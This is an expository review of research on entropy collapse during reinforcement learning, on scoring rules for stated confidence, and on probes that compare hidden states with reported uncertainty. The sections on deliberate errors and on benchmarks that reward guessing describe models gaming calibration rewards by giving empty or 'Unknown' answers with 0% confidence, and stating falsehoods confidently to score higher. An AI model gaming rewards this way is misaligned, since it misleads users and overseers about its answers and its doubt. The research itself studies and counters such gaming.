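Reinforcement learning on math and coding problems can quickly use up a model's entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, without an entropy bonus or a penalty for diverging from a reference model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, both figures were above 90%.

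A simple curve described the relationship between entropy H and performance R:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between, and performance rises steadily as that number falls. When entropy reaches zero, only one token is left at each step and performance stops rising at b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict performance over the next 200 steps, with a typical error of about one percentage point. They caution that other models and training data have produced different patterns.

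They also derived the cause of the fall. Let A(a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better than average it turned out. For a simplified policy with a separate logit for every action, one small training step changes entropy by about

−η · Cov(ln π(a), π(a) · A(a))

where η is the size of the step and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy falls when the likelier actions are also the better ones and rises when a rare action turns out well. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the covariance followed the fall in entropy closely. It was largest early in training and on easy questions, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a sign of good calibration.

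The covariance is more like refinement than calibration, because it depends on whether better responses have higher probability. On this account, entropy falls fastest where the model's probabilities already separate good responses from bad ones. Training uses that information to choose better responses, which pushes the probabilities towards certainty.

An ordinary entropy bonus made little difference at weights of 0.0001 and 0.001, and at 0.01 it made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not improve accuracy over other methods. A reference penalty also steadied entropy, but it lowered performance. The example with 150,000 tokens suggests that results would be this sensitive to the bonus's weight, although the weights here apply to rescaled rewards and aren't comparable with the β in that example.

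Cui and colleagues had more success by intervening on very few tokens. Covariance averaged 5.65 among the 0.02% of tokens where it was highest, against 0.003 for all tokens. Their Clip-Cov method leaves some of these high-covariance tokens out of the update, and their KL-Cov method penalizes changes to their probabilities. KL-Cov did slightly better, raising average accuracy on seven math benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers saw no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the model's performance.

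A later paper, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025), supports that last observation. It tested a bonus that switches on only when entropy falls below a threshold, set at the model's entropy before training. The model trained with this bonus ended with an entropy of 0.31 and averaged 45.4% on five math benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO runs ended with entropies between 0.02 and 0.12 and averaged 44.1% to 45.0%. A model can therefore improve at math without losing most of its entropy. However, after training only on math, the model with the bonus scored 6.3% on coding problems, compared with 7.9% to 12.4% for the ordinary runs.

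*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods at two model sizes and found that the ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its larger model still solved 71.0% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 77.2% for the best method. In one run of the Clip-Cov method, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses grew to the maximum length and almost never contained a final answer in the required format. Entropy alone is a poor guide to how good a model is, and it shouldn't be expected to be a better guide to how truthful the model's probabilities are.

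### Higher accuracy through certainty

Several researchers have reversed the bonus and rewarded models for low entropy. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with negative entropy as the only reward. Without being given any correct answers, it did as well as or better than models trained with GRPO and a similar method on 60,000 labeled examples. They also improved a larger model's performance on scientific coding problems without training it, by adjusting its logits to reduce entropy as it answered.

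In the two-answer example, pushing a calibrated policy to choose the first answer every time raises its accuracy from 68% to 80% without adding any knowledge. The same change removes information about doubt, because the policy's probabilities no longer show that one answer in five is wrong. The gain in accuracy can be larger over a long response, where one wrong token sampled by chance may spoil everything that follows.

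*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found improvements across several model families, but notes that two math models began at or near zero on some tests because they struggled to follow instructions. Much of their large gain may simply come from learning to answer in the expected form. The paper also found that confidence tracked accuracy best in the last few tokens of a response, which usually contain the answer.

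*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* applied the same idea to meanings instead of tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter math model to minimize semantic entropy on unlabeled questions raised its accuracy on math benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%. The model learned to give the same answer each time, even if the wording varied. This training removes disagreement between the model's answers whether or not the common answer is right, so it weakens disagreement as a warning of error more directly than a fall in token entropy does.

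There is also a theoretical case for lower entropy. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) considers a model that learns from correct examples and only has to produce an answer that a checker will accept. The model needs to avoid wrong answers, but it doesn't need to learn how often each correct one appears. The paper proves that training with cross-entropy can fail at this task when examples are limited, while a loss that narrows the set of possible outputs succeeds. It uses an entropy penalty as a practical approximation to that loss. The resulting probabilities aren't meant to represent frequencies.

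### Right and wrong responses under different bonuses

Few experiments vary an entropy bonus and then measure whether confidence still matches or predicts accuracy. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) reports both ECE and AUROC after reinforcement learning, but it uses entropy to set a target for a model's expressed uncertainty rather than rewarding entropy itself. Most work on entropy collapse is about exploration and reports accuracy.

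Jin and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and entropy weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative weight penalizes entropy. For each model, they compared the average log-probability per token of correct and incorrect responses. Before training, correct responses generally had higher probability. Training with a weight of 0 made both kinds of response more probable and narrowed the gap between them. The negative weight strengthened both effects, while the positive weights weakened them, 0.002 more than 0.001.

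This is good evidence that a bonus limits the rise in confidence, including confidence in wrong responses, but weaker evidence about calibration and refinement, because Jin and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC for these models. They say that a well-calibrated model should give right responses higher probability than wrong ones, but that describes refinement rather than calibration.

The gap can narrow without refinement getting worse, just as the range of logits could under label smoothing. If training divided every response's average log-probability by ten, the gap would shrink but the order of the responses, and so AUROC, would stay the same. The narrowing that Jin and colleagues saw could be a loss of information or only a change of scale, and a positive weight could be preventing either one.

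Averaging over all the tokens in a response adds to the uncertainty. Most of those tokens belong to the reasoning, where a step can be phrased in many acceptable ways, so the bonus may have preserved variety in wording without preserving much doubt about the answer. Grouping the responses by final answer and calculating AUROC from the group sizes would separate doubt about the answer from variety in wording.

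## Rewards and penalties on the confidence a language model states

An entropy bonus acts on every token of a response, not just on the answer. Researchers can instead have the model write its confidence after its answer, for example "80%", and make the reward depend on that number. A program checks whether the answer is correct, so researchers can score the stated confidence the way they would score a forecast's chance of rain. The confidence the model learns to state depends on the scoring rule.

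### Four rules and their best responses

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states a confidence c between 0 and 1. A Brier reward is the negative of the Brier score. Its expected value, −(c − p)² − p(1 − p), is highest when the model states the true probability, c = p.

A developer who finds a model too sure of itself might add a flat penalty, γc, that grows with stated confidence. The slope of the expected reward then becomes −2(c − p) − γ, which is zero at

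c = p − γ/2

With γ = 0.2, the best confidence to report is 10 percentage points below the answer's actual chance of being right. Anyone who knows γ can add the 10 points back, unless the reported confidence is zero. Confidence can't be negative, so the best report is zero for every answer with less than a 10% chance of being right.

Another rule works like a bet. It pays c for a right answer and charges λc for a wrong one, where λ is a fixed multiple. The expected reward is

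c · [p − λ(1 − p)]

This is linear in c, so the best report is 100% if p is above λ/(1 + λ) and 0% if p is below it. When λ = 3, the threshold is 75%.

The last rule drops the number and lets the model abstain by replying "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Answering is worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

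on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points.

| Chance of being right | Brier reward | Brier with flat penalty, γ = 0.2 | Bet, λ = 3 | Abstention, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | Abstain |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 0% | Abstain |
| 70% | 70% | 60% | 0% | Abstain |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 100% | Answer |
| 95% | 95% | 85% | 100% | Answer |

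The bet and the abstention rule both show only whether the chance of being right is above 75%. The bet is misleading, because its 100% looks like a probability.

### Keeping the incentive to answer well

A Brier reward used alone can favor wrong answers if the same training also shapes the answers. Stating 70% confidence in an answer that has a 70% chance of being right earns −0.21 on average. A model can earn 0, the highest possible reward, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

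Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, remove this incentive by adding 1 point for a right answer. At the honest report, the expected reward becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p²

Since p² rises with p, the model earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The 70% answer now earns 0.49, while a deliberate error still earns 0.

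The result depends on the weights. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 50%, so a deliberate error has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at a hard question. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the break-even point is about 65%. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite bonus for correctness fully solves the problem for the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no upper limit.

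A flat penalty also weakens the model's incentive to give its best answer. With γ = 0.2, the combined reward is (p − 0.1)² when p is above 10% and zero when it is below, so on the hardest questions the model gains nothing by giving its best answer instead of a random one.

The combined reward can be built by adding up abstention rules with different thresholds. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove that adding up abstention rules over many thresholds never gives a model a reason to misreport its confidence or answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose a model that states confidence c is treated as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. If each threshold t has weight 2(1 − t), a right answer gets 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one gets −c². These are exactly the rewards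 under correctness minus the Brier penalty.

### Training the answer and the confidence together

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, the researchers removed one or both paragraphs, which made some questions nearly impossible to answer. The model reasoned, gave its answer, listed possible sources of error and stated its confidence.

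They compared it with a model trained only on correctness. The confidence in that model's answers came either from the model's own statements or from a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the answers. They tested each version on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, math, science and common sense.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
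|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 54% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 54% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 50% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with second model | 63.0% | 66% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 58% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 62.1% | 69% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 68% | 0.21 |
| Correctness plus log score | 59.5% | 68% | 0.07 | 53.6% | 67% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone stated 90% or more for almost every answer, and its AUROC was no better than chance. Under the combined reward, its reports spread across the scale and separated right answers from wrong ones much better, at a cost of 0.9 points of accuracy. (The probabilities of the answer tokens in the correctness-only model had an even higher AUROC on HotpotQA, 72%.)

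Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about possible errors. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip that reasoning, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the reasoning to the model rewarded only for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tasks, where an ECE of 0.21 is better than 0.46 but still large. The researchers also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the model's confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The total stayed close to 100% on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar tasks, where the model sometimes stated high confidence in contradictory answers.

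A good ECE can be misleading, as it was on CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar sets. All the models answered about 90% of its questions correctly. The correctness-only model stated 85% to 100% confidence there, as it did everywhere, so it appeared well calibrated by coincidence.

In math, the combined reward lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 and raised AUROC from 47% to 67%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 72.7%. The second model had the same ECE and a higher AUROC, 78%. A short round of training on examples of careful checking, before the reinforcement learning, raised the combined approach's AUROC to 78% too, but lowered its accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 50.9% to 43.8%. Much of that loss was superficial, because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the instructions raised accuracy to 49.8%.

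### Repeating the experiment on other models

Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training on two more models. The ECE of OLMo-2-7B was 0.09 with the combined reward and 0.38 with a reward for correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.23 and 0.36. Each model's accuracy differed by less than a point between the two rewards.

Separation on HotpotQA improved much less. AUROC was 58% for both models, up from 51% and 53%. OLMo-2 was right 61.3% of the time, so stating 61.3% for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.24, the same as its actual score. Qwen3-8B scored 0.28, worse than it could have scored by stating the same confidence every time. On these questions, both models were close to forecaster A, who gives every question the same confidence. They did better on the unfamiliar tasks, with AUROCs of 65% and 71%.

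The original Qwen2.5-7B beat stating the same confidence for every answer on HotpotQA, with a Brier score of 0.21 against about 0.24. The gain is modest, and the drop in ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 makes it look larger than it is.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward, combining correctness with the Brier score, but it also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, not just after its answer. Tan and colleagues mention two other recent rewards, neither of which is a proper score. One is based on the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and the other is based on the risk-coverage curve.

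### Training only the confidence

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to keep the reward from affecting the answers. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer trivia questions, then held each answer fixed while the model stated a confidence from 0 to 10. The reward was a logarithmic score, ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1. They kept c slightly away from 0 and 1 so that the penalty stayed finite.

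They trained the model on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and also tested it on medical exam questions and common-sense questions.

| Test | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 | 0.023 | 58.6% | 85.9% |
| MedQA (medical) | 0.448 | 0.115 | 50.8% | 66.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 | 0.293 | 54.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model's stated confidence was mostly 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards it covered much more of the scale, including low values. This reward also raised AUROC by 27 points, whereas label smoothing usually narrows the range of confidence and often lowers AUROC.

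The improvement carried over only in part. On CommonsenseQA, the confidence became more informative but the ECE did not improve. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a similar imbalance on TriviaQA itself, with an excellent AUROC of 91% but a mediocre ECE of 0.15. This pattern is closer to that of forecaster C, whose figures are wrong but can be corrected.

Damani and colleagues got a much weaker result when they adapted this approach. They took their correctness-only model and applied a Brier reward only to its stated confidence and the analysis before it. ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 53%. They suspect the earlier training made the model a poor starting point, perhaps by reducing its entropy too much. The two experiments also used different models, questions and scoring rules, so the cause of the weaker result is unclear.

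### Deliberate errors in practice

When Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration across the whole response, accuracy fell to zero. The model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its expected calibration error was a perfect 0.00.

They also built a small guessing game to test a reward that combines correctness with a logarithmic score. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five outcomes and had to predict the next one. With the Brier term, it was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The same reward did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA.

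Tan and colleagues found them on realistic questions too. They used four sets of questions to train three small models with many different rewards. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing and on the easy part of DeepMath, a collection of difficult math problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
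| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the Brier term doubled, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on hard ones, as expected from a break-even point of 50%. The loss was larger with the logarithmic score, which has a higher break-even point. Some of the models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

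The theory doesn't predict when the damage will appear. Doubling the Brier term made almost no difference on Big-Math, a broader collection of math problems, even on hard questions the model got right only 32% of the time. Tan and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They found that giving the logarithmic score about a fifth of its usual weight prevented the damage on all four sets.

### Tests that reward guessing

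A model trained to report doubt can still lose to other models on the tests that people use to compare them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of scoring is a major reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

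Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40. The second guesses and gets 8 of them right. An ordinary test gives the first model 60 points and the second 68, although the second made 32 false statements. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the first still scores 60 and the second scores −28.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric an admission of ignorance may still score lower than a fair answer that contains made-up facts. They conclude that adding new tests for false statements won't help much while the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

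Kalai and colleagues propose adding the abstention rule to existing tests and stating the threshold in the instructions, because a model can't otherwise know how cautious to be. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. At t = 0.1, the penalty for an error is only a ninth of a point, so the second model's guesses, which are right 20% of the time, would raise its score on average. (For t = 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that adjusts to each stated threshold can do best at all of them, and testers can check whether a model adjusts by comparing its right and wrong answers as the threshold changes. Kalai and colleagues say that existing models may or may not behave this way.

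They argue from incentives and do not measure how much of the problem the grading causes. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article about the paper, evaluations don't directly cause false statements but mostly encourage guessing over honesty about uncertainty. Experiments by Damani and colleagues support the part of the argument about training. When they rewarded only correctness, stated confidence carried no information, and changing the reward restored some of it.

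### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also use the abstention rule in training. The usual version gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for abstaining. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if p exceeds r, so r serves as the threshold t.

Damani and colleagues trained a model this way with r = 0.5, then told it never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, but its ECE of 0.31 and AUROC of 61% were much worse than those of the model trained with the Brier term. This is expected because the reward only requires the model to distinguish chances above 50% from chances below it. A threshold can help a user who needs the model to decide whether to answer, but it is little help to one who needs a probability.

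They also warn that abstaining can limit learning. A model with a 10% chance of solving a hard problem gets a higher reward by declining, but then it gets no practice at problems of that kind. GRPO compares several responses to the same question, so if every response is "I don't know", the question provides no training signal.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Across several models and datasets, moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

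### Does this training teach blanket hedging?

A flat penalty on confidence encourages a model to hedge on everything or refuse to answer, because it rewards the model for understating its confidence in every answer. This is a common objection to punishing confident errors, but a proper scoring rule also penalizes underconfidence. Under the Brier rule, if an answer has a 90% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.16 higher for stating 50% than for stating 90%.

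A proper score also penalizes hedging that is perfectly calibrated. If forecaster B stated 80% for every question, as A does, B's ECE would stay at zero but B's Brier score would worsen. A model that can tell its likely errors from its likely successes therefore scores better if it states lower confidence in the likely errors.

The objection is stronger against abstention. With a threshold of 75%, B would answer only the 60 questions it rated at 95%. It would avoid 17 of its 20 errors but also withhold 23 of its 80 right answers. Its score would still rise from 20 points to 48, because each error loses 3 points. Forecaster A would answer all 100 questions and score 20. If B could better tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it would withhold fewer right answers. Lowering the threshold could also make it withhold fewer, but only by letting through more errors.

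The combined Brier reward has lowered measured accuracy only slightly. Damani and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on the training task by 0.2 to 0.9 points for three models, compared with training on correctness alone. Tan and colleagues found differences of at most about two points for Qwen2.5-3B across all their sets. But these figures measure only accuracy, and a model can keep its accuracy while stating nearly the same confidence for every question. The AUROCs of 58% for OLMo-2 and Qwen3-8B suggest that this partly happened.

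Proper scores also differ in which mistakes they penalize most. The Brier score penalizes a report that is 10 points too high as much as one that is 10 points too low. Tan and colleagues designed some proper scores that penalize overconfidence more and others that penalize underconfidence more. The best report is the true chance under all of them, but training never reaches the optimum exactly. The models' average confidence generally shifted in the direction that was penalized less.

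For a stated confidence c, the most cautious of these scores gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. It gives no incentive for deliberate errors, but that does not rule out lower accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems was 33.1% with this reward, compared with 53.1% when it was trained on correctness alone. One possible reason is that the reward for trying is small. If the model reports its confidence honestly, an answer with a 30% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, compared with 0.09 with the combined Brier reward and 0.30 with correctness alone.

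## Whether reported uncertainty matches what the model knows

Accuracy, ECE and AUROC all describe a model's output. To test faithfulness, researchers also need to know what the model's internal state indicates about an answer. The usual tool is a probe that they train on the model's hidden states, here to predict whether an answer is right. They record the hidden state h at one point in each response, for example just before the answer, mark the response right or wrong, and fit

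probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The researchers then compare the probe's AUROC on new questions with the AUROC of the model's reported confidence.

To judge a penalty, researchers would need the AUROC of both the model's reported confidence and the probe, for the same model trained with and without the penalty. If the penalty lowers the AUROC of reported confidence from 80% to 70% but the probe's stays at 85%, the model has kept the information and reports less of it. If the probe's AUROC falls to 72%, the model has lost much of the information, or the probe can no longer detect it. A gap between the two figures in the penalized model doesn't show that the penalty caused it, because the model trained without the penalty may have one too.

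AUROC is the better basis for this comparison, because a probe trained on right and wrong answers will usually be well calibrated whether or not it finds anything new. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compared a probe with the stated confidence of a model that forecasts events. Their AUROCs were almost identical, at 75.6% for the probe and 75.8% for the stated confidence, but the probe's ECE was 0.044 and the model's was 0.093. The stated confidence was already about as good as the probe at indicating which forecasts to trust, but it was less well calibrated.

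### Probes against stated confidence

Other models' stated confidence leaves out more of what they know. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two open reasoning models answer 1,000 questions from each of four factual collections, ten times each. They trained a linear probe on one collection, TriviaQA, and tested it on all four. On EntityQuestions, Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 81%, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 91%. On NQ-open, the AUROC was 71% for stated confidence and 83% for the probe. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the model gave a usable confidence in only 90% of its EntityQuestions responses and 72% of its NQ-open responses, while the probe scored them all.

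The probe's low ECE is only partly due to its training on marked answers. Xi and colleagues also used TriviaQA to fit a rising curve that converts stated confidence into expected accuracy. The curve cut the ECE on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, about as low as the probe's. On the other three collections, it left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with about 0.06 for the probe.

The probe was much worse at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, with AUROCs of 65% and 64% for the two models. It mainly detects which questions a model can answer. This makes the probe useful for setting a confidence figure, but its results are weak evidence that a model knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one.

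The probe also misses some errors. In a multiple-choice test, Qwen3-14B sometimes chose the same wrong answer no matter how the researchers ordered the options. The probe gave those answers an average 67% chance of being right. A faithful report would still be too confident here, which is what Yona and colleagues mean by an honest mistake.

### What the probe may have learned

The main objection to this method is that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading something the model uses. A hidden state contains information about the question, such as its topic and length. If a model usually fails on questions about record labels, a probe can predict failure from the topic, even if the model has no estimate of its chance of being correct.

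One control is to keep the probe simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, citing Hewitt and Liang (2019) and Belinkov (2022). *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that, with 600 training examples per subject, linear probes had the lowest calibration error, while larger probes mainly overfitted. But simplicity isn't enough, because a linear probe can still pick up a question's topic.

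Researchers also have to test a probe on different questions from the ones used to train it, because hidden states from the same response closely resemble each other. The chain-of-thought study therefore divides its questions into five groups and tests each group with a probe trained on the other four.

Another control is to measure how well superficial clues predict success. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) trained a probe to predict, before a model wrote any code, whether its first attempt would pass the tests. The length of the request alone had an AUROC of 66%. The probe reached 88%, even after the researchers removed the part of the hidden state that could be linearly predicted from length. Xi and colleagues built a similar baseline from the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the stated confidence and the token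 probabilities. For Qwen3-14B, its AUROC was 86% on TriviaQA but averaged 70% on the other collections, slightly below stated confidence alone.

A stricter control would train the same kind of probe on a different model's hidden states for the same questions. If that probe predicted the first model's errors equally well, the signal would reflect the questions rather than the first model's knowledge. Even a probe that passed all these checks would show only that the information is present in the hidden states. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

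### Answers a model can recognize but not produce

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) tests whether models know specific answers, not just which questions are hard. It measures knowledge of a fact as the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one scores higher. This is close to an AUROC within a single question. External scores use only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability of writing the answer or of replying "correct" when asked to judge it. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has read the question and the answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

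They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

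The table shows Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
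| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks both right answers first, so by this definition the model knows the fact perfectly. But the probe gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being right, so a perfect ranking doesn't necessarily mean high certainty.

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on separate questions that the model could answer, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model itself had produced, so the probe couldn't do well just by detecting hard questions or implausible answers. The probe also did more than track the probability the model gave each answer. For 7.2% of questions, no correct answer appeared in 1,000 samples and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

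Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the most common answer reached 22.0%. Xi and colleagues cite *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), by Servedio and colleagues, as evidence that a model's internal states are a weak guide to which of its own sampled answers is right. Xi and colleagues also report AUROCs of about 65% within a question, which is consistent with this. How much factual knowledge models hide is therefore in dispute. Gekhman and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, so their results show that a gap can exist but not that a confidence penalty causes or widens it.

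### Sounding unsure and being unsure

A model's wording can also be a poor indicator of its uncertainty. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, compared how hesitant answers sound, as rated by another language model, with semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies across repeated answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-open and only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. The PopQA figure probably exaggerates the mismatch because the model refused 43% of the questions. Consistent refusals sound very unsure, but their semantic entropy is low because they all mean the same thing.

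Ji and colleagues then looked for hesitation inside the model. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model answers hesitantly, subtracted the average for questions that it answers firmly, and scaled the result to a length of 1. Adding a multiple of this vector to the hidden states made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them firmer. This is causal evidence, which a probe alone can't provide. The vectors from the three question sets pointed in similar directions, especially in the middle and later layers.

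To correct mismatches, they added the vector when their detector flagged a likely false answer, scaling it in proportion to the gap between semantic entropy and hesitation. On NQ-open, confident false answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.2% to 26.2% of all responses. A random vector of the same strength reduced them only to 35.2%, so most of the effect depended on the vector's direction. But the correction also raised refusals from 9.1% to 19.6% and lowered right answers from 50.7% to 47.7%.

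If one direction controls how unsure a model sounds, training that penalizes stated confidence could shift every answer along that direction without changing how unsure the model is. This is an inference, because Ji and colleagues did no such training. It fits a 2026 finding by Kumaran, cited by Xi and colleagues, that a model's stated confidence is a much better predictor of whether it will answer or abstain than of whether its answer is right.

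### Neurons that flatten the output

Token probabilities can also change separately from the computation behind them. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how certain neurons in the last layers do this. Just before a model computes its logits, LayerNorm rescales the hidden state to a standard size. The logits barely depend on some directions in the hidden state. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768, and "entropy neurons" write almost entirely to them.

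Suppose the part of the hidden state that determines the logits has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds 17.3 in a direction that has no direct effect on the logits. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total length becomes about 20. LayerNorm then shrinks everything twice as much, which halves the logits, just as a temperature of 2 would. Reported confidence falls, but the order of the answers doesn't change.

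Stolfo and colleagues tested this account by setting each neuron to its average activity while holding LayerNorm's scale fixed. This removed a substantial part of six entropy neurons' effect on the loss but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found entropy neurons in several families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

These neurons appear to limit the loss from confident mistakes. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about the next token. Holding one entropy neuron to its average from before the repetition cut the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right and prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

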